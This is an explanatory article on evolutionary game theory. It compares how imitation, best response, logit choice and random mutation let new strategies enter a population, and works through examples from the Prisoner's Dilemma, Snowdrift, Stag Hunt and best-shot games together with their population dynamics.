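# Copying, best response and mutation: how new strategies enter and spread in evolutionary games

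## Three ways a player can come to use a new strategy

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread and disappear in a population whose members play the same game repeatedly. A game is any situation in which a player's payoff depends on other players' choices as well as their own. Classical game theory studies what perfectly rational players would do. Its best-known answer is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Evolutionary game theory instead assumes that players follow a simple rule and adjust as play goes on. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* dates this approach to books by John Maynard Smith and Robert Axelrod in the early 1980s. In biology the adjustment happens through inheritance, since animals with successful strategies leave more offspring, while among people it happens through learning.

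A player uses an update rule to decide whether to keep or change strategy. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, builds such rules on two assumptions, inertia and myopia. Inertia means that players reconsider only now and then. Myopia means that when they do, they respond to the present state of play without forecasting. A commuter shows both by taking the same road for months, then switching one morning because of the current traffic.

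The rules also differ in whether a player can take up a strategy that nobody in their neighbourhood uses, which directly affects how new behaviour arrives. A player's neighbourhood is the set of players they interact with and whose strategies they can see. On a grid or a social network, it may be only a handful of people. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, it is the whole population. Players who copy cannot take up a strategy that is missing from their neighbourhood. Players who work out their best reply or change at random can, though the conditions for each are very different.

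### The two-strategy game

Much of the research uses a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Four numbers describe it.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R | S |
| **Player defects** | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. Shifting or rescaling all four payoffs together does not change the players' incentives, so researchers often fix R = 1 and P = 0 and vary only S and T. Amaral and Javarone (2017), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, vary S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, which covers four different games.

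In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0. Suppose the police hold two burglars separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves two; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves three. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner. Measured in years saved compared with both confessing, the payoffs are R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. Confessing saves a burglar one year whatever the partner does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both confess. Overfishing is an everyday case with many players. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) includes it among its examples of immediate private gain at a collective cost. Each fisherman profits from a larger catch, but the stock collapses when all of them catch more.

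The Snowdrift game has T above 1 and S above 0. Two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift can each shovel or sit in the car. If getting home adds 1.5 to each driver's payoff and clearing the road subtracts 1, split equally when both shovel, then R = 1, T = 1.5, S = 0.5 and P = 0. Each driver would rather the other did the work, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

The Stag Hunt, with T below 1 and S below 0, comes from a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Cooperation is the better choice only if the other player cooperates. A shift from driving to public transport can have the same form. Ye and colleagues use it as an example of a norm that benefits people when everyone adopts it but disadvantages anyone who adopts it first. In the remaining game, Harmony, T is below 1 and S is above 0, so cooperation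 is the better choice whatever the other player does, and there is no dilemma.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, trace the dilemmas to two tensions. The first is temptation: when T exceeds 1, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The second is risk: when S is below 0, a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Snowdrift has only the temptation, the Stag Hunt has only the risk, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma and mutual cooperation is the only one of Harmony, while both are equilibria of the Stag Hunt. In a well-mixed population playing Snowdrift, the equilibrium is a mixture in which a share S/(S + T − 1) of the players cooperate. With the two drivers' payoffs, this share is one half.

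### Copying a neighbour

Imitation means copying a strategy seen in another player, usually one who earns more. In a version common in simulations, a player picks one neighbour at random and compares payoffs. If the player earned u and the neighbour earned v, the player takes over the neighbour's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − u)/k)).

Physicists call this curve the Fermi function, and the constant k sets the amount of noise. At k = 0.1, the value that Amaral and Javarone use, a player copies an equally successful neighbour half the time, one who earns 0.1 more 73 per cent of the time, and one who earns a full point more almost always. The player also copies a neighbour who earns 0.1 less in 27 per cent of cases. Other forms of imitation rule out copying a less successful neighbour. Under proportional imitation, a player copies only a neighbour who earns more, with a probability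 proportional to the gap. Under "imitate the best", the player takes the strategy of the highest earner in view.

In all of these variants, a player can switch only to a strategy that a neighbour already uses, and the payoff gap affects whether the player copies it. In a finite population, everyone eventually holds the same strategy, and *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) points out that a population that only imitates can never leave such a state. Reaching that state may take a long time, and Szabó and Fáth note that this time grows very rapidly with the size of the population.

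### Working out the best reply

Under best response, a player switches to the available strategy that would give the highest payoff if the neighbours repeated their last choices, whether or not any of them uses it. If several strategies tie, the modeller has to add a tie-break rule, such as keeping the current strategy when it is among the best.

Best response requires more knowledge than copying. A copier only needs to see what neighbours play and earn, whether that means one neighbour under the Fermi rule or all of them under "imitate the best". Szabó and Fáth observe that a best responder must know what the co-players are doing and every option that exists, and they doubt that this is always possible in complicated real situations. *Evolving Rules* (2025) reports that experiments often find people using both imitation and best response, in proportions that vary with the information players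 receive.

The logit rule is a noisy best response. A player adopts a strategy with probability proportional to exp(U/k), where U is the payoff which that strategy would bring against the neighbours' current choices. With only two strategies this takes a simple form. A player who earns u, and who would earn w after switching, switches with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − u)/k)).

The rule approaches exact best response as k goes to zero and a uniformly random choice as k grows large. In between, players are more likely to choose strategies with higher payoffs, so errors that lose a lot of payoff are rarer than errors that lose little.

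The formula is the same as the one for copying, except that a logit player compares u with w, the player's own hypothetical payoff, instead of v, the payoff a neighbour actually earned. This similarity has caused some confusion over names. *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026) calls the copying formula the "logit rule", whereas Szabó and Fáth, like Amaral and Javarone, use that name only for the comparison with w.

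Imitation and best response both depend on payoffs, but they can favour opposite strategies. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) calls rules "extrinsic" when players compare themselves with others and "intrinsic" when they compare with their own potential payoff or a target of their own. In the public goods game, for example, players pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally. Suppose there are four players, each can contribute 1 or nothing, and r = 5. If two contribute, the pot grows to 10 and everyone receives 2.5, so a contributor nets 1.5 and a free-rider 2.5. A contributor who compares these payoffs will want to copy the free-rider. But if that contributor stopped, the pot would shrink to 5 and they would net only 1.25, so their best response is to keep contributing.

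Foster and colleagues prove a general version for well-mixed populations. If every defector always earns more than every cooperator, and mutation favours neither strategy, then the long-run share of cooperators cannot exceed one half under a broad class of copying rules, including the Fermi rule. This holds even where each player would gain by cooperating. Under intrinsic rules, the share can exceed one half.

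### Changing at random

In mutation, a player switches to a randomly drawn strategy regardless of payoffs. When the players are people, researchers often call this exploration or experimentation. In a typical model, a player who can revise their strategy draws one at random with a small probability μ and otherwise follows the usual update rule. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) interprets these draws as new people entering the population, one generation replacing another, or someone experimenting. Mutation continues even when every strategy is already present.

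The draw usually covers every strategy, including the player's current one, so some draws change nothing. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), the draw is among eight strategies. With two strategies, half the draws have no effect, and the chance of a switch is μ/2. The code in the textbook chapter *Extension to any number of strategies* works this way. However, mutation rates from different papers are not always comparable. Foster and colleagues attach the rate to each strategy separately, so in a two-strategy game their player mutates to the other strategy with probability μ.

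A new mutant strategy starts with very few users, so chance alone can wipe it out even when it earns a higher payoff than the strategy around it, as Szabó and Fáth note.

### Two questions that sort the rules

The rules differ in whether payoffs affect a player's change of strategy and whether that change can bring in a strategy that is absent from the neighbourhood.

| Rule | Do payoffs affect the change? | Can it bring in an absent strategy? |
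|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Yes: a neighbour's actual payoff | No |
| Best response | Yes: the player's own hypothetical payoff | Yes, if that strategy would pay most |
| Logit rule | Yes: the player's own hypothetical payoff, with noise | Yes, more often if it would pay more |
| Mutation | No | Yes, any strategy |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Only whether to change | Yes, if the player does not copy the new strategy |

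Win-stay-lose-shift is a mixed case. A player keeps the current strategy if its payoff reaches an aspiration level and otherwise switches to another. The payoff triggers the switch but does not direct it, because the player does not know whether the alternative would yield more. Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, uses a gradual version in which a player with n neighbours, a total payoff of u and an aspiration of A per neighbour switches with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β(u − nA))). A larger β makes the threshold sharper. In a two-strategy game, the player can only switch to the other strategy, whether or not anyone already uses it. With more strategies, the player may draw one at random or copy a neighbour's, but copying cannot introduce a strategy that is absent from the population.

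### A player whose neighbours all do the same

A numerical example shows these differences. A player plays one Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, against each of four neighbours, and the player's payoff is the sum from the four games.

Suppose that the player and all four neighbours cooperate, so that the player earns 4. Under imitation the player keeps cooperating, because whatever the neighbours earn, there are only cooperators to copy. Under best response the player defects at the first opportunity, since defecting against four cooperators would earn 4 × 1.5 = 6. Under mutation the player switches to defection with probability μ/2 at each revision, or once in 200 revisions on average if μ = 0.01. This probability would be the same if T were 0.5 and defecting reduced the player's payoff by 2.

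Suppose that all five defect, so that the player earns 0. Imitation again changes nothing, because the player has no cooperator to copy. Cooperating alone would earn 4 × (−0.5) = −2, so a best responder keeps defecting. If S were 0.5 instead, the game would be Snowdrift, cooperating alone would earn 2, and a best responder would cooperate. In both games, mutation leads to cooperation with probability μ/2.

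In the Prisoner's Dilemma, best response can introduce a defector among cooperators but never a cooperator among defectors, while mutation does both at the same rate. More generally, best response introduces defection into a cooperating neighbourhood when T is above 1, and cooperation into a defecting neighbourhood when S is above 0. The same two inequalities distinguish the four games.

| Game | T | S | Best response to four cooperators | Best response to four defectors |
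|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift | above 1 | above 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | below 1 | below 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Harmony | below 1 | above 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Best response allows players to adopt a strategy that no one is using, but in the Stag Hunt it never leads them to do so. Ye and colleagues describe the same result in a coordination game on a network, where players earn something only by matching their neighbours. When everyone follows the status quo, no best responder will leave it first, even if everyone would be better off with an alternative, so change has to come from outside.

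The logit rule allows moves against the player's interest, but it is a poor substitute for mutation when such moves greatly reduce the player's payoff. With S = −0.5 and k = 0.1, a lone player among four defectors loses 2 points by switching to cooperation, and does so about twice in a billion revisions. Mutation at μ = 0.01 produces the switch more than two million times as often. If S were −0.01, the player would lose only 0.04 points, and a logit player would switch in 40 per cent of revisions.

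In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a win-stay-lose-shift player does the opposite of a best responder. Suppose the player aspires to 0.5 per neighbour, or 2 in total. Among cooperators, the player is satisfied with 4 and keeps cooperating, even though defecting would earn 6. Among defectors, the player is dissatisfied with 0 and tries cooperating, which earns −2.

### What counts as an innovative rule

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, call a process imitative if strategies missing at the start never appear, and innovative if they may. Szabó and Fáth likewise class imitation as non-innovative and best response as innovative, and count a strategy as missing when nobody in the population uses it. Amaral and Javarone count it as missing when it is absent from the player's neighbourhood. On a network, this definition restricts copiers more,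 because a player surrounded by cooperators cannot copy defection until a neighbour defects, even if half the population already does.

Mutation is separate in both of these accounts. Szabó and Fáth discuss it under its own heading, as a change that happens at a constant rate and does not depend on the other players. Amaral and Javarone explicitly distinguish mutation, which can create diversity, from an innovative update rule, under which an individual can choose a strategy that does not appear in the neighbourhood. Takesue instead counts both mutation and win-stay-lose-shift as sources of innovation.

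The broader usage is fine for asking whether a missing strategy can appear at all, but it obscures important differences in which strategy appears. If a population of copiers all defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, adding mutation will occasionally produce cooperators, but adding exact best response instead never will.

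## What the population equations say about a strategy nobody plays

In a large population, the luck of individual players largely cancels out, so a differential equation can describe how each strategy's share changes. In *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, Sandholm calls this equation the mean dynamic because it gives the expected motion of the underlying random process. Each update rule has its own equation, and the equations differ most when a strategy's share is zero.

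### Four equations

Suppose players choose among n strategies, and let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i. The shares add up to 1 and together make up the population state. Fᵢ is the payoff to strategy i in the current state, F̄ is the average payoff across the population, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which xᵢ changes. On average, each player gets one chance to revise their strategy per unit of time.

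The replicator equation is the standard equation for copying:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄).

The replicator equation began as a model of natural selection, and Mertikopoulos and Viossat note that theorists only later reinterpreted it as a model of imitation. It can be derived from proportional imitation. A player who is revising their strategy meets someone at random, who uses strategy i with probability xᵢ. If strategy i earns more than the player's own, the player copies it with a probability equal to the payoff gap. The factor xᵢ in the equation comes from the random meeting. If xᵢ is zero, nobody ever meets a user of strategy i, so its share stays at zero however high its payoff would be.

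Mutation adds a second term. If players redraw at random with probability μ per revision, the equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − μ) xᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄) + μ (1/n − xᵢ).

When nobody plays a strategy, the copying term is zero and the strategy's share grows at the rate μ/n, whatever its payoff. In Sandholm's version for two strategies, the mutation term is twice as large because a mutant always switches to the other strategy.

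Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, introduced the best response dynamics, which Matsui took up again in *Best response dynamics and socially stable strategies* (1992). In any short interval, a small fraction of players notice what the population is doing and switch to a best response. Let Bᵢ be 1 if strategy i is the only best response to the current state and 0 if it is not a best response at all. Then

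dxᵢ/dt = Bᵢ − xᵢ.

An unused strategy grows at the full rate of 1 if it is the only best response, and does not grow if another strategy has a higher payoff. When several strategies tie for best, the revising players can divide among them in any proportion.

The logit dynamics replace Bᵢ with the probability that a logit player chooses strategy i:

dxᵢ/dt = Lᵢ − xᵢ, where Lᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/k) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/k).

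The sum runs over all n strategies, and k is again the amount of noise. Lᵢ is always positive, so every unused strategy appears, though one with a low payoff may appear at a tiny rate.

| Equation | Growth rate of a strategy with share zero |
|---|---|
| Replicator | 0 |
| Replicator with mutation | μ/n, whatever the strategy pays |
| Best response | 1 if it is the only best response, 0 if it is not one |
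| Logit | Lᵢ, which is higher for better-paying strategies |

### How long a better strategy takes to spread

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, a defector earns on average 0.1 more than a cooperator, whatever the mix of players. Suppose that everyone cooperates at first, and let x be the share of defectors.

Under the replicator equation, the share of defectors x follows dx/dt = 0.1x(1 − x), so it stays at zero if it starts there. If x starts at 0.001, the odds of meeting a defector are 1 to 999, and the logarithm of these odds rises by 0.1 per unit of time. The share therefore reaches one half after ln(999)/0.1, or about 69 units. It takes about 23 units to grow from 0.001 to 0.01, 24 more to reach 0.1, and 22 more to reach one half.

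Random redraws at μ = 0.001 introduce defection when nobody plays it, and its share reaches one half in about 53 time units, sooner than under copying alone from a starting share of 0.001. Mutation adds defectors at a rate of about 0.0005 per unit, which is more than copying adds until their share passes 0.005, after about 7 units. Copying alone takes 16 units to reach that share from 0.001. After that point copying adds more defectors than mutation does, so a mutation rate ten times lower lengthens the total time by only 23 units, whereas a payoff advantage ten times smaller lengthens it by about 255.

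Under exact best response, every player who revises chooses defection, so dx/dt = 1 − x and x = 1 − exp(−t). The share of defectors reaches one half after ln 2, or about 0.7, time units. The size of defection's advantage doesn't affect this result, because a best responder reacts only to which strategy has the higher payoff.

Logit players react to the size of the payoff difference. With k = 0.1, defection reaches one half in about 1.2 units of time but levels off at 73 per cent, because players still choose cooperation 27 per cent of the time.

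| Rule | Starting share | Time to one half, advantage 0.1 | Time to one half, advantage 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0 | never | never |
| Replicator | 0.001 | 69 | 691 |
| Replicator with redraws at 0.001 | 0 | 53 | 308 |
| Smith | 0 | 14 | 139 |
| Logit, k = 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Best response | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The Smith equation helps explain the gap between copying and best response. Mertikopoulos and Viossat describe it as a small change to proportional imitation, in which the player draws a candidate strategy from a list of all strategies, each equally likely, instead of meeting another player. The player still adopts the candidate with a probability equal to the payoff gain. In the example, a cooperator draws defection half the time and then adopts it one time in ten, so dx/dt = 0.05(1 − x). Drawing from a list allows defection to appear when nobody plays it and cuts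 the time to 14 units. Best response is another twenty times faster because players consider every strategy and always take the better one.

The figure of 69 also depends on how strongly copiers react to a payoff gap. With the Fermi rule at k = 0.1, the copying probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent, so the net flow towards defection is 0.46 per meeting instead of 0.1, and defection takes about 15 units of time to rise from 0.001 to one half. A strategy that starts at zero stays there however strongly copiers react.

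### What a best responder has to know

The speed of best response depends on information, which in most games includes a good estimate of what the population is doing. In the snowdrift example with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, shovelling is the better choice when fewer than half of the other drivers shovel. A driver who believes the share is 51 per cent when it is 49 per cent will wrongly choose not to shovel.

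In Gilboa and Matsui's model, players respond to a state close to the true one, since nobody can tell exactly how a whole society is behaving at a given moment. Gilboa and Matsui compare the players to buyers and sellers in a competitive market, who watch prices without knowing the structure of the economy. Each player is too small to affect the whole and has no reason to worry about retaliation. Players also don't have to assume that others are rational, as they do in much of classical game theory. The model requires less of players than classical theory does, but much more than copying does. *Best reply correspondence and dynamics* (2013) recommends the best response dynamics as a plausible description of how highly rational and highly informed people behave.

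Exact best response also requires players to notice very small payoff differences. If the best strategy's payoff falls just below another's, every revising player immediately chooses the other strategy instead. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) argue in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that only players with extremely accurate information could behave this way. Under the logit dynamics, a tiny change in payoffs changes the choice probabilities only slightly.

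### Where copying can come to rest

Universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is still a rest point of the replicator equation, since there are no defectors to copy. Under best response, the population can rest only at a Nash equilibrium, because anywhere else some revising players would switch. Gilboa and Matsui show that play can also cycle indefinitely. They prove that every game has at least one set of states that the population can move around in but never leave.

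Weibull's (2012) lecture notes on evolutionary game theory list two standard results for the replicator equation in a well-mixed population. A state that is stable against small disturbances must be a Nash equilibrium. If play starts with every strategy present and converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Universal cooperation, which is a rest point but not an equilibrium, therefore lasts only while the share of defectors is exactly zero.

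Mutation makes such states disappear. In Sandholm's example, which has the incentives of the Snowdrift game, the replicator equation has three rest points: everyone using one strategy, everyone using the other, and a stable mixture with two thirds using one of them. With any mutation, the two uniform states stop being rest points, and the population approaches a state near the mixture from every starting point. *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics* shows more generally that, as the mutation rate μ shrinks towards zero, the remaining rest points can approach only Nash equilibria. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, for example, the population settles at about 1 per cent cooperators when μ = 0.01 and 0.1 per cent when μ = 0.001.

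### The best-shot game

On a network, copying can lead away from equilibrium even when both strategies are common at the start. In the best-shot game, for example, households decide whether to buy a ladder that their neighbours can borrow. Access to a ladder is worth 1, and buying one costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. A household earns 1 − c if it buys, 1 if it does not buy but at least one neighbour does, and 0 otherwise. Each household would therefore rather borrow than buy, but would rather buy than have no ladder to use.

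Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, works out what happens when a fraction q of players revise in each round by proportional imitation. Let ρ be the share of contributors, the households that buy. A free-rider never copies a neighbouring contributor, because that contributor's ladder already gives the free-rider a payoff of 1, against the contributor's 1 − c. A contributor who looks at a neighbouring free-rider sees a payoff higher by c and copies with probability c. If players meet contributors in proportion to their overall share, then

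dρ/dt = −qcρ(1 − ρ).

This is the replicator equation for a strategy with a constant disadvantage, so contributing dies out from any starting share below 1. With c = 0.5, q = 0.1 and half the players contributing at first, fewer than 1 per cent still contribute after 100 rounds. Everyone ends up earning 0, although any player could earn 0.5 by contributing.

This happens because contributors compare themselves only with neighbouring free-riders, all of whom benefit from their contribution. Free-riders with no contributing neighbour earn nothing, but no contributor is next to them to make the comparison. If players instead compared average earnings across the population, the result would change. With four neighbours each and c = 0.5, contributors would earn more on average than free-riders once fewer than 16 per cent of players contributed.

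Mistakes in copying do not lead to a Nash equilibrium either. Cimini lets free-riders copy a lower-earning contributor with probability ε. If ε is below c, contributing still disappears, and if ε is above c, everyone ends up contributing. Neither state is a Nash equilibrium. When everyone contributes, for example, a player would gain by free-riding. Once everyone uses the same strategy, mistakes cannot bring back the other one, because players can only copy a strategy that someone is using.

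Under best response, a player contributes only when no neighbour does. On a random network where players have m neighbours on average and a share ρ of all players contribute, the chance that a player has no contributing neighbour is about exp(−mρ). The share of contributors should therefore settle where ρ = exp(−mρ), which gives 30 per cent for m = 4 and 17 per cent for m = 10.

Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2015), in *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games*, tested these predictions in simulations with networks of 10,000 players. Copying led to universal free-riding on every network, closely following the equation. Best response led to many Nash equilibria with similar shares of contributors, and the share was lower when players had more neighbours. Networks with a few highly connected players had more contributors than random networks with the same number of links, because they also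 had more players with few neighbours to rely on. Only a tenth of players could revise their strategies in each round. If all players revised together, those without a contributing neighbour could all start contributing at once, then all stop in the next round.

The best-shot game rewards players for doing the opposite of their neighbours, so copying is an especially poor guide. The same authors also study a coordination game, in which the payoff from contributing rises with the number of neighbours who contribute. In that game, copying leads everyone to the same action, which is often a Nash equilibrium. The exception is universal contribution on networks where some players have too few neighbours for contributing to be worthwhile.

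### When innovation keeps bad strategies alive

So far, access to absent strategies has helped populations to find better replies. It can also preserve strategies that are never worth using. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more in every population state. The replicator equation eliminates such strategies whenever all strategies are present at the start, and so does exact best response. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that a large class of other dynamics fails to eliminate them in some games. The class consists of all dynamics that meet four conditions:

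- Continuity: small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in how the population moves.
- Positive correlation: whenever the population is moving, growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated.
- Nash stationarity: the population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- Innovation: away from equilibrium, an unused strategy that is a best response starts to grow.

Their simplest example uses Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win worth 1, a loss worth −2 and a tie worth 0. A loss takes away more than a win adds, and under the Smith equation the population circles around the equilibrium without settling. They then add a fourth strategy, a twin that always earns the same payoff as Scissors.

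Under the Smith equation, the twins move towards equal shares. Each appears once on the list of strategies, so players switching from Rock or Paper adopt both at the same rate. Players leave each twin in proportion to how many use it, so the more common one loses more players. Under the replicator equation, new users also arrive in proportion to each twin's share, so the ratio between the twins never changes.

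The last step is to lower the second twin's payoff by a small amount d in every state, which makes it strictly dominated by Scissors. Under the replicator equation, its share relative to Scissors shrinks in proportion to exp(−dt), and it dies out. Under the Smith equation, its advantage from being rare offsets the small loss. Each time the cycle leaves many players with a losing strategy, some of them switch to the weaker twin because its payoff is higher than that of their current strategy.

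The weaker twin can survive even when its disadvantage is substantial. In numerical calculations, its share kept returning to at least 10 per cent for d up to 0.31, and to at least 1 per cent for d up to 0.66. Under a related equation in which players compare each candidate with the population's average payoff, the corresponding limits were 0.14 and 0.22. A small amount of innovation was enough to produce the effect, since the dominated strategy survived when Hofbauer and Sandholm combined nine parts replicator with one part Smith in a similar game.

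The proof for all dynamics that meet the four conditions uses a game whose payoffs push the population into a ring around the equilibrium and keep it moving there. If a slightly worse copy of one strategy is added to this game, the copy is dominated but again survives from most starting states.

The result does not apply to exact best response, which is not continuous. A strategy dominated by even a tiny margin is never the best reply, so nobody switches to it and its share decays as exp(−t). This holds only if players make no errors. Under the logit dynamics with little noise, a twin with a very small disadvantage peaks at nearly two sevenths of the population, about half of what Scissors alone would reach.

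One objection is that people will stop using a strategy once they notice it is dominated. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but reply that players in large and complicated games may not notice, because they may not know the payoffs to every strategy in every state.

The result also depends on the population never settling, because play can only come to rest at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. Cycling alone does not distinguish the innovative rules from copying and exact best response, which can also cycle but still eliminate dominated strategies. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a repeating sequence of play is stable under the best response dynamics if and only if it is stable under the replicator equation.

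Mertikopoulos and Viossat attribute the survival of dominated strategies to the advantage that innovative rules give to rare strategies, and show that some forms of copying give the same advantage. The replicator equation assumes that a player meets one other person. If a player instead looks at three people and picks one of the strategies they use, with equal weight on each, the player considers a strategy with a 10 per cent share 13.6 per cent of the time, instead of 10. Such copying rules can also preserve dominated strategies, but they still cannot introduce a strategy that nobody plays.

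Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strictly dominated, and Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem gives little reason to expect it to survive. With only two strategies, the population state is a point on a line, where a continuous process cannot cycle. It must settle, and under their conditions it can settle only at universal defection. Under Mertikopoulos and Viossat's copying rules, players who copy successful people without comparing payoffs with their own keep switching even between equally good strategies, and the bias towards rare strategies keeps operating. A slightly dominated strategy can then hold a stable share even in a two-strategy game.

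### Calculating without access to every strategy

Under best response, a player can work out a strategy's payoff and can choose a strategy that nobody nearby uses. Relative best response, a rule for games on networks, includes only the first ability. A player looks at some of the neighbours, lists the strategies they use, and chooses the one that would give the player the highest payoff.

In the public goods game with four players and r = 5, a relative best responder who contributes alongside one other player keeps contributing, as a best responder does. An imitator would tend to stop. But if all four players were free-riding, the relative best responder would have no contributor to learn from and would keep free-riding, even though contributing alone would raise their payoff from 0 to 0.25.

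Suppose that defection has an advantage of 0.1, and that each revising player sees four people drawn at random from the population and defects if at least one of them does. Defection then rises from a share of 0.001 to one half in about 2 units of time, compared with 69 under the replicator equation, so this rule has much of the speed of best response. But as with copying, defection never appears if its share starts at zero.

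Like imitation, relative best response can therefore settle in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Under suitable conditions, players reach a generalised Nash equilibrium in finite time, where nobody can gain by switching to a strategy currently available to them. Universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, because defection is not available to anyone.

### Admitting only newcomers that are best replies

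The four equations describe how a new strategy enters and grows. An older approach tests whether a population could resist newcomers at all. According to Sandholm's survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if mutants using any other strategy, even a foolish one, earn less than the existing players when the group of mutants is small enough.

Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, objected that a strategy which upsets a population may itself be very unstable, or may differ from the existing one only in irrelevant ways. He proposed counting only entrants whose strategy is a best reply to the population after they have joined. Because some differences between strategies are irrelevant, he applied the test to sets of equilibria. A set passes if no small group of such entrants can move the population out of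 it.

Weibull illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma that either player can decline to enter. If either declines, both receive 2. If both enter, each receives 4 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. A defector who meets a cooperator receives more than 4, and the cooperator receives 0. Suppose everyone declines, and then 1 per cent of the population switches to entering and cooperating. They receive 2 in most meetings and 4 when they meet each other, an average of 2.02. Players who decline receive only 2, so declining is not evolutionarily stable.

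However, the cooperating entrants are not playing a best reply. If defecting against a cooperator earns 5, an entrant who defected would do better, averaging 2.03. But if all the entrants defected, they would earn 1 when they met each other and average only 1.99, which is less than they would get by declining. No group of entrants can therefore all be playing a best reply, so the set of states in which everyone declines passes Swinkels's test. Random mutation can start cooperation in this population, but entrants who first work out their best reply will not.

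A new strategy with no advantage can still help others invade, so admitting only strict improvements would exclude too much. *Robustness against indirect invasions* analyses mutants that earn the same as the existing players but "open doors" for strategies that earn more. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, unconditional cooperators do just as well as players who retaliate against defection, as long as nobody defects. If unconditional cooperators become common enough by chance, defectors can enter and profit from them.

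## What rare mutations add to best response

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching alone, so best response alone cannot move a population out of a strict equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt where everyone hunts hare, for example, no best responder will start hunting stag. Mutation can make a few players hunt stag. They usually go back to hares at their next revision, but if enough players mutate at about the same time, hunting stag becomes the best response for everyone else.

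In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to any mix of strategies, so no number of mutants makes cooperation worthwhile, and mutation only keeps a small number of cooperators in the population. Rare mutations matter much more in games with several strict equilibria, where they can determine which one the population ends up in.

### Counting mutations

Under Maynard Smith's test, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population playing it can resist one small group of mutants. Foster and Young pointed out in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) that this test leaves out continual random shocks. A run of shocks can eventually push a population out of a state that resists each of them separately. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it does not shrink to zero as shocks become very rare. If only one state meets this condition,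 the population spends nearly all its time there in the long run.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) applied the idea to a finite population whose members can mutate in every period. Its method is to count mutations. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates the method with the following game, where the entries are the payoffs to the player choosing the row.

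| | The other plays 1 | The other plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays 1** | 8 | 0 |
| **Player plays 2** | 4 | 6 |

Subtracting 6 from each payoff and halving the result gives R = 1, S = −3, T = −1 and P = 0, so this is a Stag Hunt. Strategy 1 is hunting stag and strategy 2 is hunting hare. The story fits only loosely, because a hare hunter here earns more with another hare hunter than with a stag hunter. Everyone would prefer the equilibrium where all hunt stag and earn 8.

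Suppose 101 players each play against the other 100. If a share p of a player's opponents hunt hare, hunting stag yields an average payoff of 8(1 − p) and hunting hare yields 4 + 2p, which are equal at p = 0.4. Without mutation, a population that starts with clearly fewer than 40 hare hunters moves to universal stag hunting, and one that starts with clearly more moves to universal hare hunting. The population then stays there forever, so its starting point determines the outcome.

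Now suppose that each revising player takes the strategy opposite to the best response with a small probability μ. If everyone hunts stag, typically only a few players are mutants at a time, and best response brings them back. About 40 players must mutate together for the population to leave this equilibrium. At exactly 40, the remaining stag hunters are indifferent and may choose either strategy, and beyond that they all prefer hares. Leaving universal hare hunting takes about 60 mutations, because hunting stag is a best response only when at least 60 of a player's 100 opponents do it.

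For small μ, the probability of 40 simultaneous mutations is roughly proportional to μ⁴⁰, and that of 60 to μ⁶⁰. The second is smaller by a factor of about μ²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰ when μ = 0.01, so the population leaves universal stag hunting far more readily than universal hare hunting. As μ goes to zero, the share of time the population spends hunting hare goes to 1, so rare mutations select the equilibrium where everyone gets a payoff of 6 over the one where everyone gets 8.

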